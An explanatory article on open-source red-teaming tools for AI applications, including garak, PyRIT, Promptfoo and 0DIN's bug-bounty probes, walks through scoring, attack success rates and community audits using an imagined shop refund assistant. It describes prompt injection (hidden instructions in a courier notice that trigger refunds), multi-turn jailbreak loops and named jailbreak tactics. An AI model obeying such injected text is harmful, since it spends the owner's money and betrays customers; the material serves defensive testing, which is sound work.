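# Open-source security tools for AI applications: public attack libraries and community audits

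## What are open security tools for AI applications?

Open security tools for AI applications are free programs that attack a product built on an AI model, with its owner's permission, to find out where it fails. Most come with a collection of attacks, so testers can start without inventing their own. The tools are dual-use because their code is public, so attackers can download it as easily as defenders. NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tencent maintain the best-known projects, with some help from outside contributors.

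Most of the products under test run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

### An assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose an online shop uses such a model to answer customer email. When a message arrives, the shop's code assembles a prompt, one long text containing the shop's standing instructions (refund up to £50 for a late parcel, pass anything larger to a human), a page of the returns policy, the customer's order history and the email. The model continues the text with either a reply for the customer or a request to use a tool, here the refund function, and the code acts on it. The AI application is the model together with its instructions, documents, tools and surrounding code. Without the refund function, the same model could write foolish things to customers but could not pay anyone.

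A customer might jailbreak the assistant, which means getting it to produce something the model's developer meant it to refuse, such as malware. This would embarrass the shop, but no money would be transferred.

Prompt injection is text that makes the application follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker sends the text to the assistant, for example in an email that convinces it that the £50 limit does not apply to him. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the risk list of the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also includes accidents, where a customer's innocent wording changes what the assistant does. In the indirect form, the attacker never contacts the shop. He hides text in a fake courier notice, an honest customer forwards the notice to ask where her parcel is, and the assistant treats the hidden text as an instruction to pay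 a refund into the attacker's account.

OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as separate, so two tools can classify the same attack differently. For the shop, the useful distinction is whether the attacker defeats the model developer's rules (a jailbreak) or the shop's own (an injection).

Data leakage is another kind of failure, such as when the assistant tells one customer another customer's address. OWASP calls it sensitive information disclosure and ranks it second in the 2026 edition of the list. Prompt injection ranks first, as it has in all three editions. Yet a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work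 hard to defend against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the incident counts would look the same if practitioners overrated the danger, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

Opinion and incidents agree more closely on excessive agency, now ranked third, which means that an application has more power than its job requires, such as a refund function with no upper limit. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which the two agree most clearly. Zenity is not a neutral party, because it backs the project and works in the same market.

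Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming* distinguishes this testing with hostile or unexpected input from ordinary evaluation, which measures whether a system behaves as intended. A probe is a packaged attack, or a set of attack prompts, that tests for one kind of failure. For the shop, a probe might be two hundred emails, each of which uses a different way to hide an instruction to issue a refund. A probe library is a maintained collection of probes, and a scanner is a program that runs them and reports which ones succeeded.

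### Why ordinary vulnerability scanners miss these failures

A conventional vulnerability scanner compares a program's version with a catalogue of known flaws, or sends a malformed request and looks for a response that reveals a flaw. This works because conventional software mostly treats the same input the same way, and because a flaw, once found, has a recognisable pattern.

SQL injection is a decades-old attack on websites. It works when a careless site passes a visitor's text to its database in a way that lets the database run part of it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text in a slot that the database can never execute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such slot, because instructions and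 data arrive as one text and the model predicts what comes next. He therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He also warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly. A scanner that searched the shop's email for forbidden phrases would have the same weakness.

He advises that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. By that rule, the assistant in the example should not have access to the refund function while it reads a stranger's email, so the shop's design is questionable even before anyone tests it.

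Testing is also difficult because the same input can lead to different outputs. Microsoft's announcement of the PyRIT toolkit attributes this variation to the model, the application's logic, and the component that decides which plugins to call. Small changes in wording add more variation, so a single failed attack proves little. Suppose a hidden instruction triggers a refund on 5 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. Ten attempts would still miss the flaw about 60 per cent of the time, and a tester would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. NVIDIA's scanner garak generates ten responses per prompt by default, according to its package page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, while an attacker who can send email all day can make many more attempts.

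What counts as a failure depends on the application. A £200 refund is a breach at this shop but routine at another. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that an attack exists only relative to a policy, meaning some explicit knowledge of what the application's builder intended. Catalogues of software flaws don't contain such policies. The paper also points out that providers update models while people are using them, sometimes from one day to the next, so a test result may not hold for long. A newer model isn't always more secure, so the advice to install the latest version, which is sound for conventional software, needs checking here. In NVIDIA's own worked example, ChatGPT followed instructions in encoded text far more often than an older GPT-3 variant did.

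### Kinds of tool

The broadest kind of tool is the probe scanner, and garak is the standard example. The tester points it at a model, or at the web address of a finished application, and by default it runs every probe it has. This is an easy first check for the shop because it takes little expertise and covers many risks, including toxic text, malware, leaked training data, encoded instructions, and recommendations of software packages that do not exist (an attacker can register the invented name and wait for somebody to install it). But none of garak's built-in probes concerns refunds, so somebody has to write one.

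PyRIT is a framework of Python components for security teams that want to write their own attacks. The team chooses the goal, such as getting a refund without an order, and supplies some starting prompts. The program can then converse with the assistant being tested, choosing each new message based on the last reply. In its announcement, Microsoft said that people would still set the strategy and that the toolkit would supplement manual testing, which it still considered necessary for finding blind spots.

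Software companies also want tests that run automatically. Promptfoo fits into continuous integration, the checks that many programmers trigger with every change to their code. If the shop rewrites one sentence of its instructions and accidentally loosens the refund rule, these tests may catch the mistake before customers do.

Research benchmarks are used to compare models and defences. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, fixes a set of tasks and injection attacks so that researchers can test defences on equal terms. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools). A benchmark result could help the shop choose a model, but the benchmark doesn't test the shop's refund function. Derczynski and colleagues were also wary of security benchmarks because defenders tune their systems to score well against known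 attacks, and the score is then no longer a reliable measure of security.

Some open tools examine the software around the model. Tencent's A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) attacks agents, but it also checks the surrounding infrastructure for publicly catalogued flaws and inspects MCP servers, which offer tools to a model through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The shop's refund function might run on such a server. Model files need inspection too, since some formats can carry code that runs as soon as a program loads them. The older method of working from a list regains much of its value here, because the target is ordinary software. The security tools can have weaknesses of their own. A.I.G's web platform has no login, and its developers tell users not to expose it to the internet.

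The categories overlap a good deal. Promptfoo scans, garak accepts home-made probes, and many teams would use both.

### What an open-source licence permits

Most of these projects carry the MIT or the Apache 2.0 licence. Both allow anyone to run, copy, change and sell the code, and to build it into a closed commercial product, provided that copies keep the copyright and licence notices. Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights and requires people who change files to mark the changes. The stricter GPL-3.0, which the small injection scanner promptmap uses, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code on the same terms. On the home page of NVIDIA's *garak*, the maintainers say that many companies have built successful products on the tool.

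None of these licences restricts what the program may be used for. The accepted definition of open source rules out restrictions on fields of use, so a licence that forbade attacks on strangers would not be open source. The law still applies, and a licence to copy a scanner does not authorise anyone to run it against someone else's system. A hosted service can set stricter terms, and OpenAI tells customers of its managed red-teaming service to submit only assets that they own or have authority to test.

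Running a scan with a freely licensed tool can still cost money, because each probe is a request to a model and the model's host usually charges for requests.

### From Counterfit to Promptfoo

Tools of this kind are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021, after a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Counterfit began as a set of scripts, each written to attack one model, and grew into a general program that could attack many. It targeted the machine-learning systems of the time, such as image and text classifiers. Its attacks tried to make a model misjudge an input or to steal a copy of the model. The attack algorithms came from existing research libraries, and Microsoft designed the tool to feel like Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits that security testers already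 knew.

Microsoft's red team began attacking generative systems in 2022 and found that Counterfit no longer met its needs, because the principles and the points of attack had changed. The team went back to writing one-off scripts, added features over time, and released the result as PyRIT in February 2024. Microsoft emphasized the tool's speed. In one exercise on a Copilot product, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft did not say how many real weaknesses the exercise found, so the time saved doesn't show how well PyRIT finds them.

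Garak was already public by then. Its repository dates from May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, and later moved into NVIDIA's collection. Derczynski and colleagues argued that the tool was needed because red teamers were picking up techniques on Twitter and Discord, or waiting for academics to publish code that often needed heavy modification before it would run against other systems. They modelled garak on Nmap, which maps a network by sending packets and analysing the answers. Garak's probes send prompts, and programs called detectors examine the replies. The first probes included jailbreaks and automated attacks from the research literature.

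Promptfoo's makers first built it for production systems with more than ten million users, according to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software. Comparing prompts and models side by side is still half of what it does. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company, which has kept the tool under the MIT licence and describes itself as part of OpenAI.

### The main projects in November 2026

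Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) took licences, release dates and star counts directly from GitHub, which hosts the code, on 9 November 2026. A star is a bookmark that any registered user can add to a project.

| Project | Maintainer | Licence | Latest release | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) | 26,998 |
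| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) | 9,967 |
| A.I.G | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9 (5 November 2026) | 7,447 |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | giskard-agents 1.0.6 (25 October 2026) | 5,947 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.1.0 (4 September 2026) | 4,777 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288 (7 November 2026) | 3,209 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | MIT | 0.1.35 (27 October 2025) | 1,008 |

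GitHub stars measure how much attention a tool gets. Promptfoo leads partly because developers use it for everyday quality checks and may never run an attack, while AgentDojo is for a much smaller audience of researchers. garak had 4,420 stars in May 2025 and now has more than twice as many. This growth shows that more people have heard of it, but not whether it finds more flaws.

Release dates are a better sign of which projects are neglected. Neither FuzzyAI, which searches for jailbreaks by varying its inputs, nor promptmap has ever published a numbered release. FuzzyAI's code last changed in February 2026 and promptmap's in December 2025. A collection of attacks goes out of date quickly when the models under test change every few weeks. Active projects change often enough that their results can be hard to compare over time. For example, garak went from version 0.15.0 in June 2026 to 0.17.1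 in October. A shop that scans its assistant in both months and gets two different results cannot tell, without the version numbers, whether the assistant or the scanner changed.

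## How does a scanner turn attacks into a score?

A scanner's score is the share of its attacks that a detector counts as successes. It depends heavily on the tester's earlier choices, especially which attacks to send and what to count as a success.

### One scan through garak

Suppose the online shop points garak at its refund assistant. Garak connects to the target through a generator, which is code that takes a prompt and returns the reply. The generator also handles tasks such as logging in and managing the connection, according to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*. Any Python function or web interface can serve as a generator, as Derczynski and colleagues explain, so the tester has to decide whether to connect garak to the bare model or to the shop's whole email system. A scan of the bare model would not cover the shop's instructions or its refund function.

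A coordinating program called the harness then runs the probes. Each probe supplies its prompts and sets how often to send them. Anyone who writes a new probe should state its goal, the behaviour it is meant to cause, and a reference for the attack. garak's *Writing a Probe* ranks academic papers above blog posts, and blog posts above social media posts, as references. The shop's own refund probe would have no such reference but might still be the most useful one in the scan.

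Before the scanner sends a prompt, a buff can translate it, paraphrase it, change it to lower case or encode it, and can turn one prompt into several. The idea comes from fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many altered inputs to see whether any break it. If the shop's filter stops an attack in its original wording but not in paraphrase, testers may discover this with a buff, without inventing a new attack.

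The replies then go to the detectors, each of which looks for one kind of failure. garak uses the detectors listed in the probe. Some detectors search for fixed words or phrases, including statements that often appear in a jailbroken model's replies, such as that it no longer follows its rules. Others are classifiers, small models trained to recognise, for example, toxic language. The detector for invented software packages checks whether each recommended package exists in a public registry. All detectors make mistakes, and keyword detectors miss any failure whose wording is not on their list.

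The shop has another difficulty because garak tests systems that take prompts and return text. A detector that reads only the reply could count a false promise of a refund as a successful attack and miss a refund that the assistant paid without mentioning it. The shop would need a detector that checks the payment records, much as the package detector checks the registry.

garak's *Reading the results* goes through the output of a small scan from July 2023. The target was GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and the single probe tried to get it to swear. One keyword detector found nothing wrong in any of the 20 replies. Another, with a different list of offensive words, passed 17 of the 20, so garak printed a failure rate of 15 per cent. Both lines describe the same 20 replies, and a reader who added them together would count every reply twice.

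Garak writes a full log of the run, a shorter log of the successful attacks, and a summary page. The tester can group the summary by OWASP's risk list or by another classification, and Derczynski and colleagues note that different groupings give different top-level results from the same scan. The grouping does not affect the logs, which contain the prompts and replies, so the shop can read what its assistant wrote.

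### How PyRIT divides the work

PyRIT's parts do mostly the same jobs as garak's but have different names. Testers can recombine them, and Microsoft compares them to Lego bricks.

| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system under test | generator | target |
| Supply the attack prompts | probe | dataset |
| Rewrite a prompt | buff | converter |
| Carry out the attack | probe | attack |
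| Judge the reply | detector | scorer |
| Keep the record | report log | memory |

The main difference is that a garak probe contains both the prompts and the procedure for sending them, while PyRIT separates the two so that a team can run one dataset through many attack strategies. Older accounts call these strategies orchestrators, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* still used the term in June 2026.

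Besides rephrasing text, converters can put a prompt into a Word document or lay it over an image, and testers can stack several of them. A target can also be something other than a model, which makes it possible to test indirect injection. For the shop, the team could use a converter to turn a hidden refund instruction from its dataset into a document that looks like a courier notice. The first target would be the folder where the shop stores attachments. The second would be the assistant, which would receive an innocent question about a parcel and open the notice.

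The scorer then determines, for example, whether the application blocked the prompt or whether the attack achieved its objective. Scorers can return true or false, a category, or a point on a scale, and they can be combined. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* describes a test that counts an attack as successful only if the reply is not a refusal and a judging model also finds violent content in it. It also recommends testing through the interface that customers use, by automating a web browser if necessary, because testers otherwise risk attacking the wrong version of the model or missing faults in the code around it.

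Memory is a database of conversations, scores and results. The program needs it for attacks that run over several messages, because it has to look up what it has already sent. Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, a review of the toolkit, warns that the database accumulates harmful prompts and replies, possibly along with leaked data, and advises teams to keep it in an isolated environment. If the shop's test obtained real customers' addresses, the database would now contain those too.

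### Fixed attacks and attacks written during the test

Many of garak's probes send a fixed list of prompts in order. This makes scans easy to repeat and fairly easy to compare, as long as the probe version stays the same. But Derczynski and colleagues call this kind of audit brittle, because a fixed list covers only a small part of what people could type.

Garak can also write its own attacks. Some of its probes run published search methods, which keep altering a string of text until the attack succeeds. Another probe, described in garak's reference pages, uses a separate model to write the prompts. The developers trained that model on conversations in which people had made earlier models produce toxic text or fail in other ways, so that it would imitate those people.

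A live attacker model can respond to what the application says. If the assistant says it needs an order number, the next message can supply a false one, which no fixed list of attacks could have prepared for in detail. But two runs will contain different attacks, so a change in the score may come from the attacker rather than the application. The attacker model may also refuse to attack, and a tester could mistake that refusal for a sign that the application is secure. *Reading the report*, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, counts an attack as inconclusive if the attacker model declined its role before anything went wrong, because the target has not been fully tested.

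### The multi-turn loop

Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* that most automated methods did not misuse chatbots the way ordinary people do, over several messages. Human testers can do this, but slowly and at some expense. The paper's program, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), uses a model instead, and garak now includes a version of it.

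The loop starts with a goal, such as obtaining a refund for a parcel that arrived on time. The attacker model writes an opening message, and the assistant answers. A judging model checks whether the answer fulfils the goal. If not, the attacker reasons about what the answer reveals and how this bears on the goal, chooses an approach and writes the next message. The program keeps separate conversation histories for the attacker and the assistant, because the attacker needs its earlier reasoning but the assistant should see only the messages. By default, garak stops when the judge reports a success or after five rounds.

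A patient fraudster could continue for thirty rounds rather than stop at the limit of five. To imitate him, a tester has to raise the limit and pay for the extra requests.

The judge inside the loop only determines when the conversation stops. A separate detector produces the verdict that enters the score. If the judge wrongly classifies the attack as successful, the program ends the conversation, and the detector correctly records a failure even though the attack might have succeeded two messages later. Garak's developers recommend using different models for the attacker, the target and the detector, because using one model in several roles can cause the scan to miss successful attacks.

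The stopping rule can also affect the score when garak pursues several versions of a conversation at once. By default, garak stops them all as soon as one succeeds, and the detector examines that round. If the tester lets every version run to its end, the detector then examines only the final round, so it may miss a success in round two if another version is still going. The developers warn about this in their notes on the setting, but the resulting percentage would not show that a success had been missed.

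### Programs that choose the next attack

The attacker model in this loop already picks from a list of techniques at every turn. It might try a role-play, then split its request into innocent-looking pieces if the assistant responds warily. Giskard's scanner offers the same method, which Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* lists among attacks by agents that simulate human adversaries. The scanner also has a probe that starts with harmless questions and moves forward in small steps.

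PyRIT can now choose between whole attack strategies, using a statistical rule rather than a model. Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* gives the default rule as "epsilon-greedy" with a value of 0.2. This means the program usually picks the technique with the best record so far, but one time in five it picks at random, in case a technique failed early by chance. By default, it makes up to three attempts at each objective. Some of the techniques are multi-turn attacks, so a single attempt can be a long conversation in which a model writes the messages.

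AdversaryPilot, a small, separate open-source project, adds a similar function to garak. It reads the results of a scan, recommends the next probe, and applies what it has learned about one technique to related ones. According to the project's page, people using garak alone have to choose the next probe themselves.

These programs should save money, since they send fewer requests for attacks that have no chance of working. They also make the score harder to interpret. Suppose every technique has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a given objective, and the attempts are independent. A program that gets three tries at each objective will reach about 49 per cent of its objectives, although only 20 per cent of its individual attempts succeed. If some techniques work better than others, the success rate per attempt will also rise during the run as the program uses those techniques more often, even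 though the shop's assistant has not become any weaker. Adaptive methods are a sensible way to look for flaws, but I would trust a fixed list more for comparing this month's score with last month's.

### Tests made for one application

A general probe library has no tests for the shop's £50 limit. Version 2 of Giskard's Python library addressed this by having the tester supply a short description of the application. A language model used the description to write test inputs, the library sent these to the application, and a model then judged the answers. If the shop wrote that its assistant answers emails about parcels and can pay refunds of up to £50, the generated tests might include a customer who demands £80, or one who never placed an order. The quality of the tests is limited by the description, so if the shop forgot to mention the limit, the model would have no basis for testing it.

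Microsoft's RAMPART (Risk Assessment and Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming), released in May 2026, starts from a known weakness or a specific worry. It builds on PyRIT but runs inside pytest, which many Python programmers already use to test their code. The Hacker News reports that engineers write an adapter to connect their agent to the test suite, and then write the tests themselves. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, told the site that PyRIT is best suited to security researchers examining a finished system from outside, while RAMPART is for engineers still building one.

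Suppose a red teamer discovers that a hidden instruction in a courier notice triggers a refund. With RAMPART, an engineer can write a test for this flaw, which might otherwise only be described in a report. The test plants the notice, asks the assistant where the parcel is, and fails if the assistant calls the refund function. The team runs the test to confirm the flaw, repairs the application and reruns the test. It stays in the suite and can run again after every change, as Promptfoo's tests do. It checks only for this attack and close variants, so somebody still has to discover other attacks.

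### The attack success rate

The usual formula is:

attack success rate = attempts that the detector labels as successes ÷ all attempts

Suppose the shop runs four probes of 100 prompts each, with one reply per prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Probe | Successes | Attack success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Direct injection | 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
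| Instructions hidden in courier notices | 25 of 100 | 25% | 17.5% to 34.3% |
| Data leakage | 3 of 100 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| All four together | 40 of 400 | 10% | 7.4% to 13.3% |

The overall rate is 10 per cent, but one in four hidden instructions works, and these are the attacks that cost the shop money. If the shop enlarged the scan with a fifth probe of 600 prompts that never succeed, the overall rate would fall to 4 per cent, but the courier notices would be just as dangerous.

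The Wilson interval shows how much the luck of a limited sample could have shifted each rate. For an observed rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the courier notices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17.5 to 34.3 per cent. Even the lower figure is above the whole interval for the overall rate, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But the formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful if the 100 prompts are variations on one trick.

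Garak uses another method, the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the results and measures how much the rate varies between them. According to garak's *Reporting*, it gives an interval only when there are at least 30 results. The interval accounts for detector errors if somebody has measured the detector's error rate. Otherwise, the calculation assumes the detector makes no errors.

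### Retries and missing results

An attacker who can write again needs only one success. Garak therefore also reports a figure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a breach. It borrows the method from a 2021 paper on models that write code. If c of the n replies to a prompt were breaches, then:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. With one breach in five replies, hit@1 is 20 per cent, hit@3 is 60 per cent and hit@5 is 100 per cent. Garak averages each figure over all the prompts.

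Hit@5, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in five tries, can differ between two tests with the same ordinary success rate. Suppose a scanner collects five replies to each of 20 prompts, and 20 of the 100 replies are breaches, for an ordinary rate of 20 per cent. If every prompt succeeded once, hit@5 is 100 per cent, and a fraudster could take any of the prompts and keep trying. If four prompts succeeded every time and the other 16 never did, hit@5 is 20 per cent, and the shop has four reliable attacks to study and perhaps a single cause to fix.

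Tools also differ in which results they include in the denominator. Suppose RAMPART runs a test 100 times, with 10 unsafe results, 60 safe ones, 20 that it could not determine and 10 errors. Microsoft's *Results and Reporting* defines the attack success rate as unsafe results divided by all results except errors, which gives 10 out of 90, or about 11 per cent. Garak leaves out replies that it cannot score, and by that rule the same test would give 10 out of 70, or about 14 per cent. Strands Agents also excludes attacks that end in an error. In its sample report, three of six attacks succeeded and one ended in an error, so the rate is 60 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent it would be if the error counted as a successful defence.

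A successful attack also means little if the application would have misbehaved without it. If an assistant pays £200 to anyone who politely asks, an injection that obtains £200 is no evidence that the assistant is vulnerable to injections. Most scans lack a control for this, but garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature, still experimental in July 2026, that first checks what the target does without any attack. The feature also separates an attack's technique from the behaviour it seeks, so a tester can try one technique against many behaviours.

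### From many rates to one grade

To show whether a pass rate is good or bad, garak compares it with the rates of other models. Its developers run the same probes on a collection of recent models of different sizes, with no more than two from any provider. garak's *Calibration* describes the resulting Z-score as the target's pass rate minus the average pass rate, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the models differ). If the shop's assistant withstands 75 per cent of some attack, while the other models average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, its Z-score is +1. That is well above average, but a quarter of the attacks still work. The comparison also suits the shop poorly, because the developers prefer openly downloadable models for their collection, and none of those can pay out money as the shop's assistant can.

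Garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and keeps the lower of the two, so a model with a low pass rate still gets a low grade when other models also do badly. For users who insist on a single number for the whole scan, garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes a calculation that sorts the results into tiers by the importance of the probe, takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the top two tiers, and gives the first tier twice the weight of the second. The harmonic mean is an average that low values pull down sharply. Four first-tier grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. If every second-tier grade were 5, the final score would be 3.3.

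This score is a better summary than the pooled rate of 10 per cent, since one bad result visibly lowers it. But the shop still can't tell from a 3.3 that the problem is in its courier notices, and garak's developers say that relying on the number instead of the full report is a security risk.

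## What do outside testers contribute?

Outside testers mainly contribute new attacks, which others can turn into probes. They find a great many, but many of these are variations on a few methods. The public can seldom tell whether the developer fixed what a tester reported.

A community audit is an examination by people outside the developer. It can be a public competition, a bounty programme that pays for findings, or volunteer work on a free tool.

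### How a discovery becomes a probe

Suppose one of the online shop's customers attacks chatbots as a hobby and gets the refund assistant to write malware. His only evidence is a screenshot. Before his trick can become a probe, other people must be able to repeat it on other models, and a program must be able to tell whether it worked.

An outside tester who finds a successful attack first has to reproduce it. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* argues that a single failure proves it is possible, so people who explore models have little interest in repeating an attack. But a probe is meant to be run repeatedly, so the tester would have to try the attack in fresh conversations and on other models, and keep the exact wording. The tester would then normally tell the model's developer and wait before publishing anything.

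To offer the probe to garak, he copies the project's code to his own GitHub account and adds the probe with its documentation and tests. He then sends a pull request asking the maintainers to merge his changes into the official version. According to garak's guide for contributors, the maintainers review almost every request, usually discuss the code with its author, and credit him starting with the next release.

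Many discoveries would fail at this stage. garak's maintainers want each new probe to use an attack that differs from those already in the library, and a paper or an experiment must show that the attack gets something out of a model that wasn't obtainable without it. They also suggest a minimum of about 30 varied prompts, since a score based on one prompt means very little. To meet that minimum, the hobbyist would need about 29 variations of his message, which he can generate from a template. These requirements also spare other users redundant requests.

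A contribution also has to fit the project's subject. The maintainers describe garak as a toolkit for security rather than for content safety or bias, so a tester who found that the assistant is ruder to customers with foreign names might have to report it elsewhere.

Finally, the probe needs a detector. The maintainers ask contributors to name a probe after its technique rather than the harm it targets, so someone has to match the technique with a suitable detector.

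### One jailbreak, from report to scanner

Many AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their own bounty programmes, so a tester may need another buyer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN (the 0Day Investigative Network) in 2024 to pay for such findings. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* advertises four rates:

| Severity | Bounty | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | A jailbreak in a single message that leaks no data |
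| Medium | $2,500 | An attack over several messages, or one that works on models from different providers |
| High | $5,000 | Theft of sensitive data, or misuse of a tool |
| Severe | $15,000 | Running the attacker's own code, or leaking one customer's data to another |

The hidden refund instruction in the courier notice would probably count as high severity, because the assistant misuses a tool. But 0DIN covers only the models and applications on its published lists, and one shop's assistant is unlikely to be on them.

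0DIN's staff review each report, place it in a taxonomy of jailbreaks and, if they think it suitable, turn it into a probe. One such probe came from Ron Eddings, who reported a method that got several models to reproduce copyrighted text. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Placeholder Injection" Tactic* lists the disclosure date as 7 June 2025 and the severity as low. 0DIN tested three models and scored them from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited text they produced. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 67, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 48 and xAI's Grok 2 scored 22.

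0DIN published the finding on 29 January 2026, nearly eight months after the disclosure. The delay was not unusual. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Abbreviation Expansion"* (2025) was disclosed on 13 March 2025 and published on 23 October.

The probe followed in March 2026, when Thal (2026) announced it with five others in *JEF Framework Expansion* and credited Eddings. Thal calls them n-day probes, meaning attacks that are no longer under embargo but can still show whether an old weakness has come back. By then 0DIN was advertising its scanner with comparisons of GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, so the three models in the published scores were already old, but anyone can now run the probe on a newer model.

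0DIN ships the probe in its own add-on package, although it describes the probe as open-sourced "as part of" garak and PyRIT. Thal explains that 0DIN does this because other projects' reviews take time. This was quicker, but it meant the probe did not have to meet garak's requirements for novelty, evidence and number of prompts. 0DIN bought, judged and published the finding without review by NVIDIA, Microsoft or any other outside maintainer.

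The package also leaves the choice of detector to the user. The example in 0DIN's *Red-Teaming Integrations* pairs Eddings's probe with a detector for instructions on making an illegal drug. If the probe's prompts ask only for copyrighted text, as the disclosure suggests, this combination will report no breach even if the model reproduces a whole chapter of a novel. A user who copied the example could wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the attack. The package does contain two suitable detectors, which measure how much of a Harry Potter book appears in the reply.

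0DIN's findings also reach other collections. AVID (2026), an open database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry for another of the six that includes 0DIN's test scores. 0DIN's *Product Updates* announced a public dataset of its disclosures in May 2026, and in June it announced a connection that brings 0DIN's feed of new threats into PyRIT.

### What is free and what costs money

Mozilla released 0DIN's scanner in the same week of March 2026, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It runs on garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and reports that compare models. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 community probes in 35 vulnerability families, plus the six from the bounty programme. Companies that pay for the managed edition get nearly 500 probes based on findings that 0DIN has not yet disclosed.

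Mozilla says its scanner differs from generic tools mainly because researchers' real findings are turned into probes. This may be true for paying customers, but in the free edition at its release, the six bounty probes made up only about 3 per cent of the total. 0DIN's *Open-Source AI Security Scanner* says the free edition has no paywalled features, but this applies to the software, and users still have to pay for the newest attacks.

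Published findings can be incomplete. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Character Substitution" Tactic* summarizes the attack publicly but reserves the full prompts and their variants for subscribers. A volunteer who wanted to turn this finding into a garak probe would have to work out much of the attack independently.

There are good reasons for this arrangement, since subscriptions presumably help pay the bounties and a delay gives developers time to fix the flaws. But 0DIN also has a commercial reason to publish slowly, because it sells advance notice, which loses its value once a finding is published. The dates alone can't establish why Eddings's finding waited eight months.

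0DIN's size is also hard to judge. It advertises more than 3,500 researchers and more than 20,000 probes, but Thal reports more than 450 active probes in the scanner. The larger probe figure may be a count of single prompts, or it may include attacks that 0DIN has retired.

### Who attacks models, and why

The best description of these testers predates most bounties. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Derczynski also created garak. The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others. The group included professional red teamers, students, an artist, and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. It was overwhelmingly male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed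 to take part.

The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of video, and many included a live attack on a model. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels into categories and built a theory from them, a method called grounded theory. They stopped at 28 interviews because the last ones added little to the categories. The method is good for identifying kinds of behaviour, but it can't show how common each one is, and the paper gives few numbers.

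Inie and colleagues identify five characteristics of the activity. Participants look for a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand and build on one another's discoveries. They also have what the paper calls an "alchemist mindset", meaning they try different combinations to see what happens, often without knowing why an attack works.

Two of these characteristics partly reflect how the researchers defined their subject, because they set out to study manual attacks and looked for people who share jailbreaks openly. They acknowledged that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in a recorded interview. NVIDIA's summary of the study nevertheless calls red teaming "never malicious". That is reasonable as a definition, but it doesn't show how many people attack models with bad intentions.

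Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. Some hoped to get a job or attract attention online, and the professionals were already paid for the work. A $500 bounty might not change much for someone who would have attacked the models anyway, but it could persuade them to write a proper report.

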